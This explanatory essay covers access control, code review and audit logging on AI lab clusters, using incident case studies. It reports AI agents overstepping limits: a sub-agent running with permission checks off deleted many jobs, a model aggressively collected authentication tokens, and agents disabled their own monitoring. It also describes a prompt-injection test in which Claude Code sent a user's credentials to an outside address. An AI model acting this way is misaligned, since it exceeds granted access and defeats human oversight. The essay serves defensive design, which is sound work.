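Login keys have become common because passwords are tedious. SSH lets a user log in with a public key, which the user copies to every machine they want to reach, and a private key, which should stay secret. Davenport (2026), who led the University of Bath's response to a 2020 attack on its research cluster, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* why this secrecy is hard to police. A user can protect the private key with a passphrase but can also leave the passphrase blank. The cluster's administrator sees only the public key, and can't find out whether the private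 key has a passphrase or which machines hold it. SSH also keeps a file of the machines the user has connected to, and often another with the usernames and keys for reaching them, so anyone who breaks into the account gets a list of other machines to try.

Programs have the same problem on a larger scale. Putting the same token on every node is much easier than issuing and replacing hundreds of separate ones, but a thief can then steal it by breaking into any one node, as with Slurm's shared authentication key.

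### What a shared credential destroys

A small example shows what goes wrong when several people or programs use one credential. Suppose an evaluation team has three programs and one manager:

| Holder | Rights needed | Rights with one shared token |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Read test questions | All five |
| Scoring job | Read checkpoints, write scores | All five |
| Cleanup script | Delete old checkpoints | All five |
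| Manager | Read scores | All five |

With separate credentials for the four holders, the team grants five rights in total. A shared token must carry all five rights, so each holder gets all of them, for a total of 20. Fifteen of these are unnecessary, which violates least privilege. For example, the data loader can delete checkpoints, although it only needs to read questions.

The shared token also prevents the team from tracing an action to one holder. If a checkpoint disappears, separate credentials would point to the cleanup script, the only holder that could have deleted it. With the shared token, any of the four holders could have deleted it, as could anyone who had copied the token. The team also can't cut off one holder, because cancelling the token stops all four.

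An attack can start even from read-only access. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI removed shared reader credentials from the workloads involved.

Even an API key meant for one purpose works for anyone who holds it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The contractors could use the models but never reached the weights, so they could not copy them.

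### Stolen logins at Europe's supercomputers

In May 2020, attackers used stolen SSH credentials to get into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020). Cado Security, which examined the malware, found that some of the logins appeared to belong to university staff in Canada, China and Poland who had permission to use the machines, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*.

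The attack spread because researchers had accounts at several centres. In Britain, users typically started on a university cluster and moved up to regional and national machines, and the heaviest users collected as many accounts as they could. Davenport believes the attackers probably first broke into British systems through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. On May 12, Bath's staff identified one account with onward access to their own cluster, Balena, and by that night had concluded that intruders had used this route.

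Access permissions could not stop this, because each login was valid. They should have limited the intruders to what each stolen account could do, but another British centre found that its intruder had become root using a disguised program called ".fonts". Bath took Balena offline on May 13 and reopened it on May 22 without knowing which flaw had made root access possible. According to Davenport, the flaw was still not public as of June 2026.

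ARCHER cancelled all existing keys and passwords. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that users then needed both an SSH key with a passphrase and an ARCHER password. The password was probably the more important change, because the server can check it but can't detect whether a key has a passphrase. A stolen key alone would no longer be enough to log in, but a program that records what users type could still capture the password. Bath made recent Balena users change their passwords in case the intruders had installed such a program.

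This was also the main university password for Bath's users. With a single login, administrators can disable a stolen account everywhere at once, but the thief can use it everywhere until they do. AI labs that rent clusters from several cloud companies also have to choose between a single login and separate ones.

According to news reports, the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage. On an AI lab's cluster, the same access could have exposed unreleased models.

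### AI agents with their users' rights

A coding agent that runs under a researcher's ID can also use her SSH keys and any temporary access she has. If she gets three days' access to model weights for one evaluation, an agent fixing a chart for her in another window may be able to read the weights too.

In a February 2026 security test, an Anthropic employee tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One instruction was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. It had no obvious reason to refuse, because the instructions came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

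Agents can also collect extra access rights even when no attacker is involved. NDTV quotes an Anthropic report that described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during internal use. An agent that finds a token belonging to its user's colleague in a shared folder can use it to do things that the user can't.

The clearest case on a lab's own cluster comes from the August 2026 risk report. As rud.is summarises it, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with Claude Code's permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

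Claude Code's permission checks determine which commands the agent may run without asking. Switching them off gives the underlying account no new rights, so the account must already have had the right to delete those jobs. If the sub-agent had been able to cancel only jobs it had started, the mistake would probably have done little damage. Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

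Asking users to approve each of an AI agent's actions is a weak substitute for narrowing the agent's access rights. Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they saw more requests. An automated checker now handles many of these decisions, but it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond the agent's task. By August 2026, Anthropic was using either this kind of checker or a sandbox for its most autonomous internal agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

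Labs are under pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act under its user's, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the agent's virtual machine and gives the agent a token with narrower rights for that session. The token can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. A cluster could similarly give an agent a token that lets it read one project's code and submit small jobs, but not open the weights or the user's SSH keys. That would limit the damage from a mistake or a malicious prompt, although the agent could still spoil any file its task required it to change.

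## Who may change the code and who must read the change

An AI agent that damages a file in its own project folder affects one project, but damage to a shared scoring library affects every evaluation that loads it. Labs keep shared code in the repository, where administrators can set conditions on every change.

Two of the five controls apply here. Commit permissions determine who may write to the repository or to one of its branches, which are named lines of saved changes (commits), such as the "main" branch that most people's jobs use. Code review rules set whether anyone else has to read a change. A lab can have either control without the other.

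### Four ways to combine them

Suppose 40 researchers use a scoring library and four of them maintain it.

| Who may write | Is review required? | Who could change everyone's scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | No | Any of the 40, alone |
| The four maintainers | No | Any of the four, alone |
| All 40 | Yes, by any colleague | Any two of the 40 (780 possible pairs) |
| The four maintainers | Yes, by another maintainer | Any two of the four (6 possible pairs) |

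Letting everyone change the shared library without review is the fastest arrangement, but a typo reaches every user at once. If only the 4 maintainers among the 40 researchers can change it, careless newcomers can't, and neither can a thief who steals one of the other 36 accounts. However, a maintainer can still change the code alone, and the other 36 researchers have to ask for every fix.

If everyone can write to the repository but each change needs a review, anyone can propose a fix, but merging it takes a second person. A common refinement is to require that a maintainer approve the change. With 40 people writing, this cuts the number of pairs who could merge a change together from 780 to 150.

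These counts make review look safer than it is, because an attacker can get a second approval without an accomplice. The approval can come from a busy colleague who doesn't read the change, a second stolen account, or an AI agent's account if the lab lets it approve changes.

### How a repository enforces the rules

Administrators protect a branch to control who may change it and who must review the changes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a researcher who wants to change a branch that requires review first pushes (uploads) the commits to a separate branch. The researcher then asks to merge them by opening a pull request, which shows the change line by line. GitLab, a competing site, calls this a merge request.

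GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the conditions an administrator can attach, including these:

- **Required approvals.** A set number of people with write access must approve the pull request.
- **Code owners.** A file in the repository assigns people to particular parts of the code, and one of them must approve any change to their part.
- **Status checks.** Automated tests must pass before the merge.
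- **Signed commits.** Git, the underlying software, lets people enter any name as a commit's author. A cryptographic signature ties the commit to a key, so an impostor would need to steal the key.

A coding agent with access to a researcher's signing key can sign commits, so a signature doesn't show that a person wrote or even read the change.

On GitHub, an approval still counts after someone alters the change, unless the administrator has turned on a further setting. A researcher could get approval for a ten-line fix, add an eleventh line and merge it under the old approval. One setting cancels approvals whenever the change is altered. Another requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it. GitHub considers the first setting safer against people who slip new content into an approved request.

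By default, anyone with write access can also fake a status check by marking it as passed, so an administrator should specify which program's result counts.

Some people can bypass these rules. On GitHub, a branch's restrictions don't apply to the repository's administrators unless somebody turns on a setting that includes them. On GitLab, people with permission to push directly to a protected branch don't need a merge request, so they also avoid the approval rules, including those for code owners. By default, maintainers can also remove the protection entirely, according to GitLab's *Protected branches*.

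### What GitHub and GitLab do by default

| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Protection on the main branch of a new repository | None until someone adds a rule | On |
| What basic protection blocks | Deleting the branch or overwriting its history | The same, plus pushes by ordinary developers |
| Approval before merging | Optional | Optional |
| Limits on the free plan | No protected branches in private repositories | Approvals can't block a merge |
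| Who can get around the rules | Administrators | Anyone allowed to push directly; maintainers can also remove the rules |

GitLab's default settings are stricter, but they still let some people push code without review. The entry on pushes by developers comes from GitLab's documentation for version 17.6, under which maintainers could still push directly. In GitLab's *Default Protected Branches*, one customer complained that this left the main branch unprotected and that nobody should be able to push to it. On the free plan, anyone with at least a developer's role can approve a merge request, but a request can also be merged without any approval, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*.

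GitLab's branch rules can be hard to predict. When a project's rule and a wider group's rule both cover a branch, GitLab generally applies the more permissive one. Its documentation is also inconsistent about the effect of leaving the push setting blank. A table lists the result as "No one can push", but according to the advice below it, a blank setting doesn't restrict pushes. It is safer to select "No one" explicitly and then try to push, to check that the branch is protected.

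Large AI labs pay for business plans and employ people to configure them, so their main repositories probably don't use these defaults. The defaults matter more for the small repositories that researchers create themselves, one of which may later become a library that much of the lab depends on.

### When the cluster runs something else

Branch rules control what enters the repository but not what a cluster runs, because a scheduler such as Slurm checks who submitted a job and what resources it needs without checking where its code came from.

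Suppose the scoring library has a protected main branch and requires two approvals. A researcher copies it to the shared file system, as people do every day, and adds one line that counts a blank answer as correct. On a 100-question evaluation, the model answers 62 correctly, gets 29 wrong and leaves 9 blank.

| Code | Where it is | Approvals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved library | Main branch | Two | 62 |
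| Edited copy | Shared directory | None | 71 |

The job runs the edited copy and reports a score of 71. The researcher never tried to change the repository, so nobody has violated commit permissions or skipped a review. A colleague who doubts the result and reads the main branch will find nothing wrong with the code there. If other researchers' jobs load the library from the same directory, their scores rise too.

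To close this gap, a lab has to link the running program to reviewed source code. This requires a trustworthy record of the code's history and a check when the program starts.

### What SLSA asks of the source

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for showing where software came from. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for a repository:

| Level | Main requirement |
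|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the history, and record who changed what and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules on chosen branches, and record that they were in force |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

The author of a change can be one of the two people Level 4 requires. Approval covers only the final version, so any later edit needs another review, and code moved to another branch generally does too. *Requirements Mapping*, which documents a tool for checking these levels on GitHub, maps Level 4 to five settings: pull requests, at least one approval, cancellation of outdated approvals, code-owner review, and approval of the latest push by someone other than the person who pushed it.

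SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside packages, from review only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one researcher's prompts would have trouble meeting that condition. If a lab counts the agent's approval as the second approval, a single person may control both approvals.

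Levels also apply to individual branches. A repository's main branch can reach Level 4 even if no level is claimed for personal branches, where most research code starts.

### Google's check at the moment of launch

Google built the best-documented system for checking code when it starts, on its cluster manager Borg. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the check works:

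1. An engineer changes the code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. A locked-down build system turns the source into a program. It also signs a certificate that lists the source, the dependencies and a digital fingerprint of the result.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, which is the account that gives it access to data.
4. Borg compares the program and its settings with the policy for that identity. If they don't comply, Borg refuses to start the job, even if the person asking is otherwise authorised.
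5. If they comply, Borg issues the credentials that the job needs to reach other services.
6. At least once a day, another process looks for running jobs that no longer meet their policy and notifies the owners.

The policy normally covers command-line options as well as code, because somebody who can't edit an evaluation script might still be able to point it at a different answer file.

In an emergency, engineers can override the check by giving a reason. The system then saves a reference to the exact code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. This is better than GitHub's silent exemption for administrators because anyone who overrides the check has to expect questions about it.

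*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google, which launches more than four billion containers a week, still uses the check. Google first ran it in a monitoring mode that reported violations but did not block them. In that mode, staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so Google now usually enforces the check on new projects after a brief trial. Applying the rules to existing projects was harder, especially where teams used different tools.

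Google says a few kinds of work don't suit human review before deployment, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". This exception matters a great deal for AI labs. Google says it uses other controls for such work but doesn't name them. Development jobs without access to sensitive data may also run with fewer checks.

### Why research code is different

Production code runs unchanged for thousands or millions of users, so an hour of review is worth the time. A researcher may change a script 20 times in an afternoon and throw away 19 of the versions. Waiting for a colleague to review each version would stop the work, and the colleague would spend most of the review time on code that is soon discarded.

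Researchers also run code that branch rules don't cover. Many experiments run from a personal branch that never merges into main. Others run from files that the author has edited but not committed, so the latest commit doesn't match the code that ran.

Notebooks, which mix code, text and results in one document, are even harder to review. A researcher can run the pieces of code in any order, or delete one while its effects remain in memory. The saved notebook may then fail to reproduce its own results, and even a careful reviewer may not notice.

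Editing shared libraries in place is probably the most dangerous habit. A team installs a library once in a shared directory, and each job loads whatever version is there when the job starts. Nobody has to reinstall the library after a fix, but anyone with write access to that directory can change many people's experiments. Someone with the motives of the intern who sabotaged training at ByteDance would find it much easier to edit the library than to get a bad change through review.

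OpenAI said in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure that merging code to the deployment branch required approval from more than one person. The statement concerns the teams that build and configure the clusters, not the experiments that researchers run on them, so it leaves open whether anyone reviews a training script or a scoring library. OpenAI also restricted who could start the automated pipelines for infrastructure code, because those pipelines have access to secrets. It used the pipelines to enforce the expected configuration, usually several times a day. These protections are valuable because a bad change to a cluster's configuration could weaken every other control.

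A lab could adapt Google's approach without reviewing every experiment. One of Google's more permissive policies requires only that staff can trace a running program back to readable source, and by default Google keeps that source for at least 18 months even if nobody merges it. A research cluster could save a copy of each job's code at launch and reserve its most sensitive rights, such as reading unreleased weights or publishing official evaluation scores, for jobs built from reviewed code. In the example above, the researcher could still have run the edited copy, but the 71 could not have become an official result.

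### The changes to Grok's prompt

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how important it is for a lab to enforce review. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The same controls apply to a live product's prompt as to code on a research cluster.

In February 2025, Grok briefly withheld results that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

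On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" and promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

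xAI didn't explain how the employee got around the process. The promise of new checks suggests that at least one person could write to the live prompt directly, which would have made review a custom that staff were expected to follow. An administrator's exemption would have had the same effect. Either way, the February incident had already given the company a warning three months earlier.

After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI quoted a line from the prompt it blamed. The software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of the prompts xAI had published, and noted that xAI updated the public repository by hand. Outsiders could review every change in the repository and still not know which prompt Grok was running, just as a colleague who reads the main branch can't tell what code ran on the cluster.

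### The TanStack attack

In the xAI cases, someone inside the company changed the text directly. TanStack is an open-source project that distributes JavaScript libraries, used by many companies, through the public package registry npm. An attack on it in May 2026 got malicious code into other people's software without changing any reviewed code.

TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time:

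1. On May 10 the attacker made a copy of a TanStack repository under another name and added a malicious file of about 30,000 lines. The commit carried the forged author name "claude".
2. At about 10:49 on May 11 the attacker opened a pull request. One automated workflow waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. Another, which measured the size of the finished software, ran without asking.
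3. That workflow ran the attacker's code, which planted altered packages in a cache. TanStack's release process used the same cache.
4. At 11:31 the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it. Nobody had merged anything.
5. At 19:15 and 19:16 a maintainer merged two harmless changes from other people. Each merge started the release process, which loaded the altered packages.
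6. The malware copied a publishing token from the memory of the release machine. By 19:26 it had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes later. TanStack had no alert of its own. It admits it was somewhat lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests and made the attack easier to notice.

The weakness in the TanStack attack was in the automated steps that turn source code into the finished package. The attacker never gained write access to the main branch. Reviewing the two merged changes could not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with them. A rule requiring signed commits on the main branch would have missed the commit with the forged author name, because that commit never reached the branch. Google says it designed its build system so that one build can't influence another, a separation that TanStack's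 shared cache lacked.

The malicious packages carried valid SLSA provenance, according to GDS K S in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*. SLSA provenance records which pipeline produced a package. The record was accurate, but the pipeline had run an attacker's code, so a lab that accepts any package with valid provenance would have accepted these.

When someone installed an affected package, the malware searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and Kubernetes service-account tokens. It reached OpenAI through two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that it accessed a limited number of internal code repositories that they could read, and took a limited amount of credential material from those repositories. The repositories also held the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps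 are genuine, so the company replaced them and required Mac users to update.

OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had altered the company's software. Its statement says the two devices were in its corporate environment and doesn't mention research clusters. A bad dependency did reach an AI lab, but there is no sign that it affected a training run.

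After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to roll out a setting that makes package managers ignore very new releases. The two devices had not yet received the updated configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Researchers spotted the malicious versions so quickly that even a one-day wait would have been enough.

A cluster's package mirror could impose the same wait on every job. But urgent security fixes would also arrive late unless someone made an exception for them, and a wait only helps if somebody else discovers the problem first. TanStack warns that a more careful attacker could have stayed hidden for hours longer.

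### What review costs and what it catches

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known measurements of code review, taken at Google before AI agents wrote much code. It analysed nine million reviewed changes. Developers spent about three hours a week each on review, and the median change passed review in under four hours. For 100 engineers, three hours a week equals more than seven full-time jobs. Google had introduced review mainly so that other people could understand the code, and its developers still valued it for that, as well as for teaching and finding bugs.

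AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so there is far more code to review, but the number of reviewers has hardly grown. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. In March 2026 Anthropic said that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. With that much growth, an engineer who used to spend three hours a week on review would need nine if each change still took as long to read.

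Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer, and the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer serious faults, but the increase suggests that people had been approving many changes after only a quick look. That would fit with what Anthropic saw among Claude Code users, who paid less attention as approval requests accumulated.

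The automated reviewer comments on changes, but only a person can approve them. That seems wise for now. If similar models write and review the code, they may miss the same mistakes. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewer in the change.

None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch deliberate sabotage, which is harder to find than honest mistakes. A saboteur can choose a change that looks like a reasonable design decision, and in machine learning a slightly worse setting may cause no visible error. Review still requires the saboteur to show a colleague the change under a traceable account, which probably deters some people.

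The time spent on review depends heavily on how much code a lab chooses to cover. Suppose 40 researchers and their agents make 400 changes a week, ten of them to the shared scoring library. At 15 minutes per change, reviewing everything would take 100 hours a week, while reviewing only the library changes would take 2.5 hours.

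## What gets recorded, and whether anyone can rely on it

A lab that reviews ten of its 400 weekly changes needs a way to find out later what the other 390 did. The fifth control, the audit log, provides one. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists what a reader should be able to learn from such a log, including what happened, who started it, what it affected and where the request came from.

An audit log doesn't block anything. Its value lies in tracing damage afterwards, and in deterring people who expect the lab to trace it. It has to pass five tests to be useful:

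- It names one person or program. If ten people share the service account in the log, the lab has ten suspects.
- It covers the action in question. A list of logins can't show who edited a dataset.
- The people and programs it records can't change it or switch it off.
- It still exists when somebody needs it.
- Somebody reads it, or a program reads it and alerts somebody.

### Records that look like audit logs

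Clusters produce many other records, and people often mistake three of them for audit logs.

SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes scheduler reports on the resources each job used, which help to spot work that is spread unevenly. These records can show that a researcher's job held four GPUs for six hours, but not which files it read or changed.

A program's own output contains whatever its author chose to print, and the author can usually edit it afterwards.

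Experiment-tracking dashboards plot the scores and training loss that the job itself sends. If somebody has altered the scoring code, the dashboard will display the altered score. Dashboards usually sit on a separate server, which makes them seem more trustworthy but doesn't prevent this.

### What each layer can see

A lab can record activity in at least seven places, and each of them misses something important.

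| Layer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login records | Account, time and source address | What the user did next |
| Scheduler records | Who submitted which job, when, and on which nodes | Which files the job used |
| Kubernetes API audit | Requests to start pods, read secrets or change roles | Most activity inside a running container |
| File access | Which account opened, changed or deleted a file | What the program did with the contents |
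| Process activity | Programs started on a node, and what started them | What happens inside a single program |
| Network flow | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The contents, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Repository history | Saved changes and the accounts that pushed them | Code that nobody committed |

In the earlier example, an edited scoring library raised a model's score from 62 to 71. If the edited copy is in a shared directory and a colleague starts to doubt the result two weeks later, the login records will list everyone who connected on the day in question, perhaps 30 people. The scheduler records will include the job's owner and start time. The repository history will contain only the approved library, and the process records will show Python starting with its usual command. The network records will show nothing unusual, because the job didn't need to make any outside connections.

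Only the file-access log shows that the job loaded the library from the shared directory and that a particular account had changed the library three hours earlier.

A log entry may name the wrong person, because someone with root on one node can often write files in a colleague's name. A coding agent's changes may also appear under the researcher's ID, although process records can help tell the two apart. An investigator therefore has to match entries from several layers by account, time and job number, which is difficult if the machines' clocks are out of sync.

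A lab that doesn't have logs from the right layer may have to guess what was intended, as Anthropic did when it tried to work out which jobs a sub-agent on its cluster had meant to delete.

### What Kubernetes and Slurm record by default

On clusters that a lab runs itself, Kubernetes records no audit events unless an administrator supplies a policy file and chooses a destination for the log. A cloud company's managed version may come with logging already on.

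The policy gives each request one of four levels. The first records nothing, and the second records metadata, such as the user, the time and the type of action. The third adds the contents of the request, and the fourth also adds the contents of the response. Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches, so a broad "record nothing" rule near the top of the file cancels any stricter rules below it. The example policy in the documentation records only metadata for secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys, which is sensible because recording full responses would copy the passwords into the log.

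Slurm also records very little by default. Ubuntu's *slurm.conf*, a copy of the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, states that Slurm keeps no account records if the AccountingStorageType setting is missing. The omission is easy to notice. A start-up log in SchedMD's *Please remove AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/none from configuration examples* includes a warning that the controller is collecting accounting information but not storing it.

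| Record | What turns it on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API requests | A policy file and a destination | Misses most activity inside containers |
| Slurm job history | AccountingStorageType | No detail on code or files |
| Slurm job scripts | The job_script flag | Omits the libraries that the script loads |
| Slurm environment variables | The job_env flag | Copies any keys in the variables |
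| Slurm submission options | The cli_filter/syslog plugin | Can differ from what the controller received |

Most large labs probably store job history, because they need it to divide GPU time among teams. It is much harder to guess whether they also store job scripts. A stored copy is useful because the researcher can edit the original script after the job ends. But many job scripts are just a few lines that start a Python program stored elsewhere, so the copy may not include that program's code.

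Researchers often put API keys in environment variables, so an accounting database that stores these variables can become another place to steal keys from.

Slurm can also record how much data a job moved over the network or read from storage, which might reveal someone copying model weights. But it measures the whole node, so if two jobs share a node and one reads 900 gigabytes, the figures can't reliably show which one did. Giving each job its own node, which some labs may do for isolation, also fixes this.

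In a Slurm mailing list thread about finding which service was making too many requests, Bełzak (2025) pointed other administrators to AuditRPCs, a debugging option for tracing requests to the controller. Bełzak had only just noticed the option. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that even people who run Slurm don't necessarily know what it can log.

### How much data a full log produces

File-level logging is the most useful layer in the scoring example and by far the most expensive. The table below compares it with logging of Kubernetes API requests on a large cluster. The rates and sizes are assumptions, and those on a real cluster could be several times larger or smaller.

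| | File activity | API requests |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,000 nodes | The whole cluster |
| Events per second | 5,000 on each node | 100 |
| Size of one event | 500 bytes | 1 kilobyte |
| Data per day | 216 terabytes | 8.6 gigabytes |
| Data in 90 days | 19.4 petabytes | 778 gigabytes |

File activity on 1,000 nodes produces five million events a second, or 2.5 gigabytes, which adds up to 216 terabytes a day. The API log is 25,000 times smaller. Even if each API request produces two events, as in an example Kubernetes gives for planning capacity, a day's log takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Compression might shrink the file log tenfold, but that still leaves more than 21 terabytes a day to store, and somebody has to index the logs before anyone can search them.

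Labs don't publish which events they leave out of their logs. Judging by the volume of data involved, they can probably keep logins, job submissions, API requests and repository changes easily, and would probably drop successful file reads, short-lived processes and the contents of network traffic first. Losing the record of file reads matters because someone stealing model weights does it by reading files.

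A better compromise is to log every change to shared code and every read of a few sensitive directories. If this cut the rate on each node from 5,000 events a second to five, the log would fall to 216 gigabytes a day. The lab would then have to keep the list of directories up to date, because it won't cover a personal script that half the lab has started to use unless someone adds its directory.

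Sampling is a poor alternative to logging every event. Recording one event in 100 works well for measuring average load, but it has a 99% chance of missing a single edit to a library.

Some log events are lost by accident. When Kubernetes sends its log to another machine, by default it holds up to 10,000 events in a memory buffer and drops any that don't fit. At 200 events a second, the buffer would fill 50 seconds after the receiving machine stopped responding. Kubernetes counts the events it loses to export errors, so an administrator can set an alert on that number.

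A stricter mode refuses a request if Kubernetes can't log its arrival. A fault in the logging system could then stop people from using the cluster, which few labs would welcome. The mode would probably add nothing for a lab that copies the example policy, because that policy doesn't log a request's arrival, so there would be no logging failure to trigger a refusal.

### How long the records last

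How long a lab needs to keep its logs depends on how long problems take to be noticed. A crashed job gets attention the same day. A subtle change to training data might go unnoticed until somebody retrains the model months later, and the theft of documents might never be noticed.

Slurm can keep job history indefinitely. Administrators can set when the database deletes old records, but SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* shows that it doesn't archive them first unless configured to do so. Job scripts accumulated without limit until version 26.05 added separate settings for deleting them, according to SchedMD's *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*.

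Senator (2023), in *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed*, had asked for these settings three years earlier. Senator's site kept job history forever but needed scripts and environment variables for only two to four weeks, or eight for some projects, because support staff typically need that long to help a user with a failed job. That limit is reasonable for support, but an investigator checking in the third month would find a record that the job ran without its script or environment variables.

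### Who can switch the log off

Administrators can usually alter the records on any machine they control. One of the two destinations Kubernetes offers for its audit log is a file on the API server's disk, which anyone with root access to that server can edit. Senator's site had been trimming its Slurm database with hand-written commands, as SchedMD's staff had suggested. This was legitimate maintenance, but the same access would let an administrator delete the record of a single job.

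In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This is why no person or program should control the log of its own actions. Even without any intent to hide something, tidying up or fixing a fault can remove a record as thoroughly as deliberate tampering.

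A lab can send each event straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. Different people should administer that system, and neither researchers' accounts nor their agents should have credentials for it. Changes to the code and settings that send the events should require approval from someone outside the team that the log covers.

Somebody with root on a node can still stop it from sending new events, but can't take back the events it has already sent. A node that suddenly stops sending events is itself suspicious, so the lab needs an alert for missing data as well as for bad data.

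A lab can also make tampering easier to detect by storing in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Deleting entries from the end of the log doesn't cause a mismatch, so the lab also has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

### What Google knew about Linwei Ding

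Google had detailed logs when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files about its AI supercomputers, but it didn't search the logs until 19 months after the first upload. Ding worked on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres, and his job gave him legitimate access to much of the material. He copied the files on a work laptop, not a cluster, but the case is an unusually well-documented test of logging at a large AI company.

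The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and trial evidence reported by The Wire China give this sequence:

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account | Logged the transfers but didn't notice them |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account | Detected 66 files |
| December 8, 2023 | Denied planning to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files | Closed the case |
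| December 26, 2023 | Resigned | |
| About December 29, 2023 | | Heard from outside that Ding had pitched his own start-up in Beijing; suspended his access and searched his history |
| December 29, 2023 | Deleted thousands of files from his laptop | Logged the deletions and locked the laptop |

The total came to more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In June the judge denied his bid for acquittal or a new trial but put off one question about the espionage counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 the judge left the theft convictions in place but threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters'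 *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

According to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade* (Miller, 2026), Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He was appealing as of October 19, when MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department had sanctioned his business network.

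Logs are good evidence that someone copied a file but much weaker evidence of why. Ding's lawyers, for example, accepted that he had copied the files but said they were personal notes.

Google's logs did well on three of the five tests. They covered the uploads, they lasted long enough, and Ding couldn't alter them: his attempt to clean up the laptop became another entry. Retention mattered a great deal. If Google had kept only 90 days of history, its search in late December 2023 would have found none of the uploads from the main period. A full year of history would still have missed the summer of 2022, when Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents. (The FBI later found files in his personal account, so the logs weren't the only evidence.)

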